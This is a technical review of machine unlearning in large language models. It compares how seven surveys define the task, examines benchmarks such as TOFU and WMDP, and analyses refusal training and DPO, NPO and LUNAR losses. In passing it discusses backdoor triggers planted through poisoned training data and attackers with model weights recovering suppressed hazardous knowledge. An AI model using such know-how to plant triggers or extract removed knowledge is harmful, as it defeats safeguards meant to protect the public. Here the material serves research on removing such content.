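Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. But they argue that a test of whether the model withholds it covers only a chosen set of prompts, and the information may come back when somebody asks differently or trains the model further. Skills gained from the forget set may also survive.

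Two further cases count against relying on suppression. If a company releases a model's weights, it can't make everyone who downloads them run its filter. Bogen and colleagues note that if a person never consented to the use of her data, hiding it from users may not be a relevant remedy. Suppression can also require a company to hold more of the sensitive material. For example, Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves that others might share without consent, so that it could recognise and remove copies.

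The argument is therefore good when a company controls the whole system and has promised only that users won't see certain content, but it is much weaker when the company promised to limit how it would use the data.

### Keeping one word, with qualifiers

Since "unlearning" is already in wide use, one compromise is to keep it as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" for deletion and "behaviour unlearning" for changes in what a model does. Yoon and colleagues call this reasonable only if researchers reserve "machine unlearning" or "data unlearning" for claims about matching a retrained model, and test mainly for similarity to that model or a stated substitute. Researchers would also have to label output control as such and evaluate it by its own criteria.

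The condition is there because a new name wouldn't fix a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. Yoon and colleagues criticize papers that say their goal is to delete data and then report success because the model scores near zero on questions about the forget set. A model that refused to answer all of those questions would get the same score.

Under the condition, a developer who claimed data unlearning of Susan's phone number would compare the model with one trained without the number. If the retrained model responds to a question about Susan with a plausible wrong number, the unlearned model should do so about as often. A developer who claimed behaviour unlearning would show that the model doesn't output the real number, even when people try hard to extract it, and would make no claim about the weights. A developer who used gradient ascent could make either claim, depending on which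 test the model passed.

Two qualifiers may still be too few. In their conference slides, Yoon, Jun and No match four tasks to different uses: retraining equivalence to privacy law, refusal to safety, suppression to copyright takedowns, and editing to updating a model's knowledge. Under the two-way compromise, the last three would all count as behaviour unlearning. If a publisher asked a developer to remove a novel from a model, the developer could carry out "behaviour unlearning" that left the novel's influence in the weights, so she would still need to say which task she had done.

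## Whether the surveys confuse their targets

Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers use "machine unlearning" for too many different things. Survey writers can hardly avoid doing the same, because they have to describe existing papers. Whether they are confused depends on how they define unlearning and what they then count as success.

### A fair test

A survey confuses its targets when it defines unlearning by one kind of target, then credits methods or benchmarks aimed at another kind without telling the reader. A survey can cover several targets without confusing them, such as by describing one method for deleting Alice's record and another for reducing a model's knowledge of virology, as long as readers can tell which target each method is for.

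One sentence saying that a benchmark falls outside the definition would be enough of a warning. A general remark that unlearning is hard to define doesn't help readers work out which results apply to their problem.

Liu and colleagues mention a case where the choice of target would matter. The US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of a weight-loss app made by WW International because the model behind it contained illegally held health information from children. Liu and colleagues suggest unlearning as an alternative to destroying such a model. A company in this position has to remove the effect of particular records. A method that lowers a model's score on questions about dangerous viruses may be useless to that company, even if a survey lists the method as successful unlearning.

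### Seven surveys compared

The table applies the test to seven surveys. "Harry Potter" in the benchmarks column means Eldan and Russinovich's questions about the books.

| Survey | Stated definition | Must the forget set come from the training data? | Targets named | Benchmarks accepted | Do the authors flag the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Remove the influence of "unlearning targets" and the related capabilities | No | Data, works, private facts, toxicity, bias, hallucination, hazardous knowledge | TOFU, MUSE, WMDP, Harry Potter, toxicity tests | Yes |
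| Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) | Remove the influence of "specific information" | Not stated; they accept public text such as Wikipedia | Private data, works, bias, hazardous knowledge | TOFU, RWKU, WMDP, Harry Potter | In part: they separate knowledge from fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining |
| *SoK* (2025) | Bring outputs close to those of a model retrained without the forget set | Yes | Private data, works, harmful knowledge | TOFU, MUSE, RWKU, WMDP | In part: they separate removal from suppression |
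| *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) | Approximate a model retrained without a subset of its data | Yes | Passages, people, books, biases, capabilities | 18, including all four above | Yes |
| Lizzo and Heck (2026) | Selectively remove information and keep general usefulness | Not stated | Private data, works, bias, toxicity, planted triggers | TOFU, RWKU, WMDP, Harry Potter | No, though they ask how to define forgetting |
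| Xu and colleagues (March 2026) | Approximate a model retrained without a subset of its data | Yes | Private data, works, harmful content, reasoning steps, outdated knowledge | Eight, including all four above | No, though they call the definition ambiguous |
| *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) | Behave as if the model had never seen the removed data | Yes | Private data, works, hazardous knowledge, hallucination, planted triggers | TOFU, MUSE, RWKU, WMDP | In part: for hallucination only |

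Four of the seven definitions require the target to be a subset of the training data. The four surveys that give these definitions also accept WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, even though its makers did not need to know whether a model had trained on their forget texts. Only one of the four explains that WMDP differs in this way.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the wider target into the definition, as do two surveys that are not in the table. Barez and colleagues include behaviours in their definition, while Feng and colleagues drop the retrained model as a reference and describe each target by the prompts that might bring it out. All three groups use their definitions consistently enough that they do not confuse their targets in the sense tested here, though some readers may dislike the definitions.

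The surveys by Li, Geng and colleagues and by Lizzo and Heck are harder to judge because they define the target as "specific information." That could mean a patient's record or the whole of virology, so almost nothing the surveys include could contradict the definition, but it also gives the reader little help.

### Hazardous knowledge under a definition about deletion

The clearest mismatch between definition and benchmark is in the March 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues. They define a forget request as specifying a subset of the training data, and evaluation as comparing the unlearned model with one retrained on the rest. They then list WMDP as the benchmark for harmful content, beside TOFU for privacy and MUSE for copyright. They don't mention that WMDP has no retrained reference model, or that its forget set need not be a subset of the training data.

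Two newer benchmarks on their list fit the definition even less well. A language model writes each forget set after training, so the set can't be a subset of the training data. For Textbook, an outside model such as GPT-4o-mini divides a subject like Harry Potter into subtopics and expands each into long passages. BiForget generates the text with the model that will undergo unlearning, on the grounds that an outside model may not have learned the same things.

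Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to check that such text "truly matches the intended forget set". This suggests they have two sets in mind, the text the developer trains on and a larger body of material it stands for. Triantafillou and colleagues give that larger body its own symbol, F<sub>full</sub>. Xu and colleagues use one symbol for both, so the definition and the benchmarks appear to agree when they don't.

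They do warn that approximate unlearning is ambiguous because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, different datasets can lead to the same model. This problem of evidence would remain even if everybody agreed on the target, and it doesn't explain how a WMDP score relates to a subset of the training data.

The survey therefore fails the test on WMDP and on the generated benchmarks. The failure is limited because the survey always states whether a benchmark covers privacy, copyright or harmful content. A careful reader could notice the mismatch from this, but only if she knew how WMDP was built.

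### Capabilities as both present and future requests

In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues list biases and capabilities among the things people already ask developers to remove. But near the end, under the heading "Unlearning beyond Data", they describe requests about concepts and capabilities as a direction for future research. They cite UNCD, a benchmark for removing harmful knowledge, in both places, and also cite WMDP in the second.

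Qiu and colleagues propose two ways forward, but their survey already contains examples of both, which counts against the charitable reading that the requests exist already and good methods for them don't. One is to find and change the parameters or representations linked to an ability, which is roughly what RMU does with hazardous knowledge. The other is to use reinforcement learning with a reward that penalises undesirable text. Qiu and colleagues review Quark, which did this in 2022, and call it "pioneering work".

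Their definition also shifts. They begin with the retrained reference, then set it aside as impractical for large models. Under the goal that replaces it, the model should "no longer memorize content from the unlearn set" and should keep everything else. They describe this goal as following from the same principles, but it is a different requirement. In the earlier example of three newspapers with the same story, a model that matched the reference perfectly could still reproduce the story, and so might fail the new goal.

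Despite these problems and an untidy discussion of the future, Qiu and colleagues make it clear that the targets differ. They put WMDP and UNCD in a separate group of benchmarks that require a model to erase knowledge "regardless of its original presence". They also describe three incompatible standards for a good answer after unlearning. Some researchers want the model only to avoid the content, some want it to say "I don't know", and others want the answer a retrained model would give, even if that is a particular wrong answer.

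### Output filters and the retrained reference

In *SoK*, Ren and colleagues say unlearning should produce an output distribution p<sub>u</sub> as close as possible to p\*, the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set. They also include prompts and output filters among unlearning methods, though these leave the model's weights untouched.

The definition compares only outputs, so this is not a contradiction. Ren and colleagues state that a method may work by adding text to the prompt. Whether a filter meets their definition depends on what replaces the blocked answer.

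Suppose a retrained model, asked which school Harry Potter attends, answers "Hogwarts" 20% of the time and names other schools the rest of the time. The original model answers "Hogwarts" 90% of the time. One way to measure distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. If both models choose among the other schools in the same proportions, the original is 0.7 away from the reference. Now add a filter:

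- If the filter blocks the word "Hogwarts" and lets the model choose another school, the distance falls to 0.2.
- If the filter replaces every answer with a refusal, the distance rises to 1, because the retrained model never refuses.

By this measure, the refusing filter is worse than doing nothing. *SoK* includes both kinds of filter. One system identifies words to forbid and blocks them as the model writes, while another adds an instruction to keep the retrieved material confidential. Ren and colleagues don't distinguish the filters by how close they might come to p\*.

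The real difficulty is their claim, just after the definition, that it implies the unlearned model should give as little information about the forget set as possible. The definition doesn't imply this. In the example, a system that gives as little information as possible never outputs "Hogwarts", while the reference outputs it a fifth of the time.

Their review of evaluation follows the second idea. The general measures are overlap with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer and multiple-choice accuracy. Other measures test whether an attacker can recover the target or whether internal representations have changed. None of the measures they describe estimates the distance between p<sub>u</sub> and p\*, which they used to define the task.

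So *SoK* doesn't confuse its targets when it discusses filters, but it partly does when it discusses evaluation. Its abstract may show how this happened, since it describes the aim of unlearning as eliminating the influence of "specific training data or knowledge". The formal definition is about the data, but the tests mostly measure knowledge.

### When "true forgetting" has two meanings

A similar slip has more serious consequences in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, because the paper recommends the least unlearning that would be a meaningful defence against each of five threats. For copyrighted text, the model only has to stop producing the text in response to ordinary prompts. For private data and hallucinated facts, the traces inside the model must also be weakened. Hazardous knowledge and planted triggers require "true forgetting".

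They define true forgetting as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. They then argue that only true forgetting would resist an attacker with the model's weights, because the target knowledge would no longer be there to recover.

The argument works for planted triggers. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to the training data creates a link between a trigger phrase and a harmful response. If that link appears nowhere else in the data, a model retrained without those examples won't learn it.

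Defining true forgetting as matching a model retrained without the forget set doesn't work for hazardous knowledge. A developer might put several thousand virology papers in the forget set, but a model retrained without them could learn much of the same material from textbooks. That model would still satisfy the definition, and an attacker with the weights could still extract the knowledge. A developer who followed the survey's recommendation exactly might not get the protection it describes.

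The authors are more careful about hallucination, which they say is poorly suited to unlearning because "there is no specific training example to remove". Similar caution applies to hazardous knowledge, where there may be too many examples to find.

### Twenty-one rows counted by target

Liu and colleagues summarise earlier work in a table with 21 rows, one of which covers two papers. Each row gives the target, the method and the tests. Counting the rows by target shows how much of the early literature was about deleting data.

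The count below groups the rows by their written target. If the wording could mean either training data or something broader, the grouping is based on the material used in the forgetting test. Two rows on private information count as training data because their tests used passages that the model had memorised or that researchers had extracted from it. Rows with more than one kind of target form a separate group.

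| Target | Rows | What the rows list |
|---|---|---|
| Particular training data | 7 | Labelled examples, memorised passages, private information |
| Behaviours | 3 | Toxicity, unwanted sentiment, repetition, gender and profession bias |
| People | 3 | TOFU's invented authors |
| Facts | 2 | Answers from a question set, sensitive facts |
| A work | 1 | Harry Potter |
| A hazardous capability | 1 | Knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
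| More than one kind | 4 | Combinations such as harmful replies, Harry Potter and hallucination |

Particular training data is the largest group but makes up only a third of the rows. The two rows on private information could reasonably go under people, which would leave training data and people with five rows each. Copyrighted works are more common than they look, because they appear in all four mixed rows as well as the one row that is only about them.

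Only four rows list closeness to retraining as the goal. All four involve text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, though two also cover generated text. Liu and colleagues mark each with an asterisk to warn that nobody can check whether a large language model meets this goal, because retraining is impractical.

Even these four differ from one another. One uses a version of SISA and lists no test of forgetting, presumably because the procedure keeps the deleted examples out of the final model. Another puts mislabelled examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so its goal is to make the original model imitate a retrained one.

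The figure of four counts only stated goals, so it understates how often researchers had a retrained model to compare with. Five more rows use TOFU, which supplies one, so a comparison with retraining was the goal or was available in nine of the 21 rows. No such comparison appears in the target and test entries for the other 12.

All these rows fit Liu and colleagues' definition, which covers capabilities as well as data. But their advice on evaluation still relies partly on the older definition, since they call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Retraining can't be the standard for a request such as "remove Harry Potter content wherever the model learned it" until somebody has listed every text to leave out. They concede that finding the forget data in a pretraining set is hard even when retraining is affordable.

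The surveys also recommend membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a given text. This makes sense when the forget set came from the training data. If a developer wrote the forget set after training, the model never trained on it, so the test can't measure forgetting.

### How four benchmarks fix the target

When a paper's definition is vague, the benchmark usually determines the target. Qiu and colleagues list 31 later studies that used TOFU, 17 that used WMDP, ten that used MUSE and three that used RWKU. Seven of the studies tested on both TOFU and WMDP, so researchers commonly evaluate one method against two kinds of target.

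| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Size | Retrained reference? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | What it learned about certain invented authors | 200 authors, 20 questions each | Yes | Answers distributed like the reference's |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | About 10.9 million tokens in all | Yes | Less quotation and knowledge, judged beside the reference |
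| RWKU | Knowledge of a famous person | 200 people, 13,131 questions about them | No | Failure on those questions and success on related ones |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in three fields | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No | Accuracy close to guessing |

**TOFU** teaches the model what it will later have to forget by fine-tuning it on all 4,000 questions and answers. It then asks the model to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which cover two, ten or 20 authors. It also fine-tunes a fresh copy on only the remaining authors, as the reference. Questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts test what the model has kept.

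TOFU tests forgetting on invented authors, who appear nowhere else in the training data. Deleting the data therefore has the same result as forgetting the person, so people who define unlearning differently can still agree on which models pass. This makes the test well controlled, but a poor guide to handling a request to forget a real person, who will appear in thousands of unlisted documents.

Ren and colleagues note that models tend to lose recently learned material, such as facts added by fine-tuning, during any further training, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. They also point out that the questions a model should still be able to answer in TOFU closely resemble the ones it should forget. This makes damage to the model look smaller than it might be for a developer who doesn't know in advance what people will ask her to remove.

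**MUSE** also fine-tunes the target into the model, but the target is real text, and the fan wiki that the model should keep covers some of the same events as the Harry Potter books. Forgetting the books' text is therefore different from forgetting their story, and MUSE scores the two separately. It also tests larger forget sets and successive unlearning requests, which makes it closer than TOFU to what a publisher would face.

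RWKU uses 200 real people and does no fine-tuning, instead checking that models already know about them. Of the questions about these people, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank and 2,879 ask for short answers. Most of the other 6,984 are presumably the adversarial ones, which come in nine types. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. Together, the two sets of questions define what the model should forget and what it should keep. If a fact about a person is in neither set, the benchmark doesn't specify whether the model should have forgotten it.

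**WMDP** provides papers and passages for developers to train on, but it measures the result with multiple-choice questions. A good score after unlearning is close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A much lower score, such as 5%, would be suspicious, because the model would need to recognise the correct answers to avoid them. The benchmark can't show what a model trained without the passages would have scored, so success means lacking the knowledge the questions cover, whatever its source.

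The choice of what to keep matters as much as the choice of what to forget. Lizzo and Heck describe BLUR, a benchmark made by researchers who thought existing tests made the two too easy to tell apart. For example, a question about Botox for migraine is ordinary medicine, but Botox is also a toxin that could interest someone planning an attack. BLUR puts terms related to the forget material into harmless questions, and combines questions about material to forget with questions about material to keep. Existing methods often did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple baselines sometimes beat sophisticated methods. The high scores on the original benchmarks had depended partly on a clear separation between the two kinds of material, which real requests may not have.

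### What a TOFU score means without its reference

TOFU's main measure of forgetting is the truth ratio. For a question x, it compares the probability that the model gives to wrong answers with the probability that it gives to a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\bar y\in A}p(\bar y\mid x)^{1/|\bar y|}}{p(\tilde y\mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

Here A is a set of wrong answers, ỹ is the paraphrased right answer and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

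A model that has learned the answer might give the right one a per-token probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, for a wrong-to-right ratio of 0.125. A model that was never trained on text about the author might give all of them 0.3, for a ratio of 1. If gradient ascent has pushed the right answer down to 0.01 while the wrong ones are at 0.2, the ratio is 20. That model now makes the right answer less likely than the wrong ones, which goes beyond losing the fact.

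The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained reference. At each possible cut-off, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios that are no higher, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares. This ranges from 0, when the two sets of ratios are distributed identically, to 1, when they don't overlap.

Suppose the reference has ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 on four questions. The table gives the largest difference from the reference for three other models. Its last column shows the result of comparing them with the original model instead.

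| Model | Truth ratios | Difference from the reference | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Well unlearned | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pushed too far | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 1 | 1 |

A small difference between a model and the reference suggests that unlearning worked. If the model is compared with the original instead, treating a small difference as success would give the best score to a model that hasn't been changed at all.

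Two surveys describe the test as a comparison of the model before and after unlearning. Li, Geng and colleagues say that a lower statistic means greater success. They also say that a lower truth ratio means better forgetting, although by the formula they print, a lower ratio means that the model prefers the right answer more strongly. Lizzo and Heck treat a p-value above 0.1 as strong forgetting. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference. Xu and colleagues correctly describe the test as a comparison with a model trained only on the data to keep.

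Lizzo and Heck report that their own method, UNLEARN, passed for all three sizes of forget set with almost no loss of general usefulness. Read literally, their description of the test means that a model passes by staying close to the original, so a method that changed nothing would get the same result. The error is probably in the wording, not the calculation, because another method, NPO, also passed despite losing much of its usefulness on the larger forget sets. Still, a reader who wrote her own test from the survey's description would pass the wrong models.

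A pass also means less on a small forget set. With 40 questions (1% of TOFU), a difference of up to about 0.27 gives a p-value above 0.1. With 400 questions (10%), the difference can be only about 0.09. A method can therefore pass at 1% and fail at 10% while staying equally close to the reference.

Researchers can also drop the reference and measure only how often the model answers correctly. A lower score is then better, so the model that removed too much does at least as well as the one that matched the reference. The questions still come from TOFU, but the target is now the ability to answer them rather than the influence of some data.

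### The surveys' defence

In fairness, the surveys didn't create this situation, since researchers in the field call many things unlearning. A survey that left out RMU or WMDP because they don't fit the classical definition would omit some of the work people most want to read about.

Several surveys also say that a definition of forgetting is missing. Qiu and colleagues list the lack of a strict and consistent definition as a challenge, and ask what the unlearn set should contain when real-world facts are connected. Xu and colleagues list the scope of forgetting as an unsolved problem. Lizzo and Heck ask whether forgetting should mean that a model fails to reproduce training data in tests or should require a formal guarantee. Li, Geng and colleagues note that most methods require the requester to supply the exact data, while real requests may be about a whole organisation or field of knowledge.

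This is a good defence of what the surveys include, but a less convincing one of putting results for different targets on one scale. Li, Geng and colleagues rate ten families of methods as high, medium or low for "robust forgetting". Gradient ascent gets "high". Reinforcement learning, where their main example is Quark, gets "medium", as does the family that contains RMU. Quark was designed to make a model's text less toxic, and RMU to reduce its hazardous knowledge. The ratings don't specify what each family was supposed to forget, so a reader can't tell whether Quark would help a model forget a medical record. The high rating for gradient ascent also conflicts with *SoK*, where Ren and colleagues collect evidence that the method mostly hides what it was meant to remove.

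The looseness of the field doesn't explain the errors about TOFU either, because TOFU's makers defined a reference. An extra column in the surveys' tables, naming the model each score is compared with or saying "none" where there isn't one, could have prevented most of these problems. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" that records who is involved, what data is to be removed, how the method works and how it performed in tests.

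A company that offered unlearning would have to tell customers whether to submit a concept or a set of documents, so commercial practice might eventually force a choice between the two. Ren and colleagues looked for real cases to see which users should submit, but in 2025 they found no commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning.

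## Whether refusal training and safety fine-tuning count as unlearning

A developer can make a chat model stop talking about a person by training it to answer every question about them with "I don't know". Developers use the same technique, called refusal training, to make models decline requests for help with weapons or fraud. If the first use counts as unlearning, it isn't obvious why the second doesn't.

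Targeted refusal training uses prompts from a forget set. If the target is a person named Alice, the set might hold 20 questions about her life, each paired with a refusal. The developer wants the model to decline those questions and similar ones but still answer questions about everyone else. In general refusal training, the developer writes a safety policy, collects requests that violate it, and trains the model to decline them. This doesn't require the model to forget anything, so it may keep its knowledge of chemistry as long as it doesn't help someone make a bomb. Safety fine-tuning is broader still, because it includes training that makes a model politer or more careful without making it refuse.

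The two kinds of refusal can overlap. A policy against giving out private addresses would cover Alice's, and Yao, Xu and Liu's forget set of harmful questions could have come from a policy. In practice, they differ in whether the developer has to check afterwards that the model has lost something or that it follows a rule.

### What the surveys accept

Liu and colleagues accept targeted refusal as unlearning. Their training objective allows the unlearning response to be an empty answer or "I don't know", as long as only prompts inside the unlearning scope trigger it. They warn that otherwise the model may refuse so often that people find it worse to use. Their table of earlier work includes a 2023 method in which Ishibashi and Shimodaira trained a model to give such refusals to questions from a question-and-answer dataset.

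Li, Geng and colleagues include preference optimization and reinforcement learning among their ten families of unlearning methods. They note that preference optimization began as a way to fit a model's behaviour to human preferences. In unlearning, the preferred answer is a refusal. They rate this family "high" for keeping the model useful and "medium" for robust forgetting.

*SoK* also covers targeted refusal, which it calls "rejection fine-tuning", but classes it as suppression-intended. Ren and colleagues explain that it is appealing because gradient ascent makes the original answer less likely without teaching the model what to say instead.

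Qiu and colleagues treat alignment as a related field and don't cover it in detail. But their list of unlearning methods includes several that teach a model to refuse. One of them, RULE, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing questions about the forget set. It also trains on difficult examples near the edge of the set to teach the model more clearly where to stop refusing.

None of these four surveys counts general safety fine-tuning as unlearning. Liu and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the mainstream way to align a model and present unlearning as an alternative to it. Qiu and colleagues describe the two methods as serving different purposes, with unlearning used for "negative alignment".

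Three of the four surveys list Quark as unlearning, which is the closest they come to an exception. Quark trains a model to write less toxic text, so it is a kind of safety fine-tuning, though it targets one unwanted behaviour at a time. If rewarding a model for avoiding insults counts as unlearning, there should be a reason to exclude a reward that covers insults, fraud and weapons together.

One possible reason is cost. Liu and colleagues favour unlearning partly because it doesn't need the expensive good answers that RLHF does. Cost doesn't separate the methods very well, since Quark trains on good and bad text and rejection fine-tuning trains only on refusals. Refusals cost almost nothing to write, though, so targeted refusal still avoids the expense of good answers.

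Two other works exclude refusal from unlearning altogether. Yoon and colleagues call training a model to say "I don't know" "policy-oriented alignment", whatever loss the developer uses. Bogen and colleagues similarly exclude every method that only suppresses outputs, though they acknowledge that researchers now commonly call such methods unlearning.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented authors, takes a position close to that of the surveys. It tests "I don't know" training as an unlearning method but sets aside what it calls "behavior level" unlearning, because alignment is a separate field. This division is reasonable on the broad view of unlearning, where the request names the target. But it separates the two by their prompts, even though the training is the same for both.

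### Three losses from one formula

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train a model on human preferences. Each training example has a prompt x, a better answer y<sub>w</sub> and a worse one y<sub>l</sub> (for "win" and "lose"). For targeted refusal, the better answer is "I don't know" and the worse one is the answer in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the loss as

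$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here p<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, p<sub>0</sub> is the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). Let r<sub>w</sub> and r<sub>l</sub> be the two ratios, which show how much likelier each answer has become since training began. Since −log σ(t) equals log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), the loss simplifies to

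$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Both ratios start at 1, so with β = 0.1 the loss starts at 10 × log 2, or about 6.9. Training can reduce it by making the old answer less likely or the refusal more likely, and changing either probability by the same factor lowers the loss by the same amount. Suppose the original model gives the old answer a probability of 90% and the refusal 0.001%. If training cuts the old answer to 0.9%, the loss falls to about 4.9. If training instead raises the refusal to 0.1%, the loss also falls to about 4.9, but the model still gives the old answer 90% of the time. Further training would probably change that, but a falling loss doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped giving the old answer.

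Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) from this loss. They treated each example in the forget set as a worse answer with no better one to go with it. Dropping the preferred answer removes the term with r<sub>w</sub>, which is the same as fixing r<sub>w</sub> at 1. They also doubled the result, so that NPO's gradient starts out equal to gradient ascent's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r_l^{\,\beta})\big]$$

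With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. Once the old answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, r<sub>l</sub><sup>β</sup> is 0.01<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 0.63, and the loss is 20 × log 1.63, or about 9.8. The loss has fallen by 4.1, compared with 4.6 for gradient ascent's loss over the same change. NPO's gradient for the answer is still 77% of gradient ascent's at this point, compared with about 2% in the earlier example with β = 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that the two gradients become the same as β approaches zero.

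A developer can also keep the refusal and drop the old answer. Maini and colleagues tried DPO, found it unstable, and used ordinary fine-tuning instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}}=L(R)+L(F_{\text{idk}})$$

L is the model's average prediction error and R is the retain set. F<sub>idk</sub> contains the questions from the forget set, with each answer replaced by one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer". The original answers don't appear in this loss. Li, Geng and colleagues credit Maini and colleagues with pioneering DPO for unlearning, but the refusal results in the TOFU paper come from this simpler method.

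None of these losses includes a term for a retrained model. DPO and NPO compare the model with a copy of itself from before the training, which Zhang and colleagues confusingly call the "reference model". If a developer replaced the forget set with requests for help with weapons, DPO would become ordinary safety training with no change to its formula. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether a method is unlearning.

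This also explains how *SoK* can list NPO as removal-intended and rejection fine-tuning as suppression-intended, although each keeps one half of the comparison in DPO. The removal label fits NPO's aim, since Zhang and colleagues set out to imitate a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues still class NPO as suppression because it doesn't guarantee a match with that model. Testing whether the knowledge can be recovered doesn't settle the question either, since *SoK* reports that it has been recovered even after the use of methods meant to remove it.

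### How refusal does on TOFU

TOFU's forget quality score is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and researchers usually count a score above 0.05 as a pass.

Maini and colleagues tested "I don't know" training alongside gradient ascent and two variants of it. No method passed, even when the models had to forget only two authors out of 200. The forgetting score never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B or 0.001 for the smaller Phi-1.5, and doubling the training didn't get any method past 0.05. With refusal training on Llama-2-7B, forgetting improved at first while the model's general usefulness fell sharply, then usefulness recovered and forgetting got worse.

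Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with NPO and more versions of refusal training. When models had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, neither "I don't know" training nor DPO passed, even at its best point in training. NPO methods passed at 5%. At 10%, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method that passed and kept the model useful.

The models trained to refuse also tended to say "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Zhang and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the developer wants only to block certain content, but not if the aim is to imitate a retrained model. NPO with the retain set instead produced fluent wrong answers in much the same form as the correct ones.

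TOFU's truth ratio helps explain why refusals do badly, because it can detect a preference for the right answer even in a model that declines to answer. In the earlier example, a model that had learned the answer had a ratio of 0.1 to 0.8, or 0.125. If refusal training halves both probabilities, the ratio is still 0.125, far from the ratio of 1 for a model that never saw the author. Maini and colleagues say the measure is useful because developers can train a model to abstain.

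A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a small classifier to choose between two labels, so the nearest equivalent of "I don't know" was a label chosen by coin toss. They measured how far each method's predictions on the forget set were from those of a retrained classifier. Ordinary training on coin-toss labels was the only method that didn't bring this distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. DPO also used coin-toss labels, as its preferred answers, but it did get below 0.005. This suggests that most of its progress came from making the old answer less likely.

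Refusal training also needs a forget set made of questions. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses "I don't know" training as a baseline on TOFU but leaves it out of tests on scientific papers, because it is unclear what a refusal would look like there. The model is supposed to continue a sentence from a paper after seeing the first half, and "I don't know" is not a sensible continuation. The same problem would arise if a publisher wanted a model to stop reciting a novel.

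### Steering a model towards refusal

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) designed *LUNAR* around the idea that an unlearned model's output should make clear that it can't answer. They call this "controllability" and want unlearning research to test for it. Like RMU, their method changes the model's activations, but it pushes them towards refusal instead of a random point.

The developer first collects reference prompts that the model already declines. These can be harmful requests, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. For the second kind, Shen and colleagues used 200 questions written by GPT-4. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the activations for the reference prompts and subtracts the average for the forget set to get a vector r. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 3), then r is (3, −2).

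Training then shifts the activations for the forget set by r and keeps those for the retain set where they were. In the notation of *TULIP* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\lVert a(x)-a_0(x)-c\,r\big\rVert+\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\lVert a(x)-a_0(x)\big\rVert$$

where a(x) is the activation during training, a<sub>0</sub>(x) is the original activation and c sets the size of the shift. With c = 1, an activation of (2, 2) for a question in the forget set should move to (5, 0).

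RMU trains the activations for the forget set toward a single point, which would erase the differences between them. LUNAR shifts them all by the same amount, so if training succeeds perfectly, it preserves those differences. That may help the model refer to the question it is declining. It also means the later layers can still distinguish one forgotten question from another.

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a benchmark that includes invented contracts. One question asks for the effective date of a contract between two made-up companies, which is 06-02-1998. A model retrained without the contract answered 05-09-2002, and the LUNAR model answered that it could not determine the date.

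They scored each model on two measures. The deviation score combines word overlap with the right answers on the forget set, which should be low, and on the retain set, which should be high. A perfect score is zero. Refusal quality measures how closely a model's answers resemble a set of good refusals. These are the results for Llama2-7B on PISTOL, with a column added for the gap between each deviation score and the retrained model's:

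| Training | Deviation score | Gap from the retrained model | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 34.1 | 0 | 0.355 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 26.3 | 0.677 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 11.3 | 0.524 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 5.7 | 0.352 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 18.3 | 0.353 |

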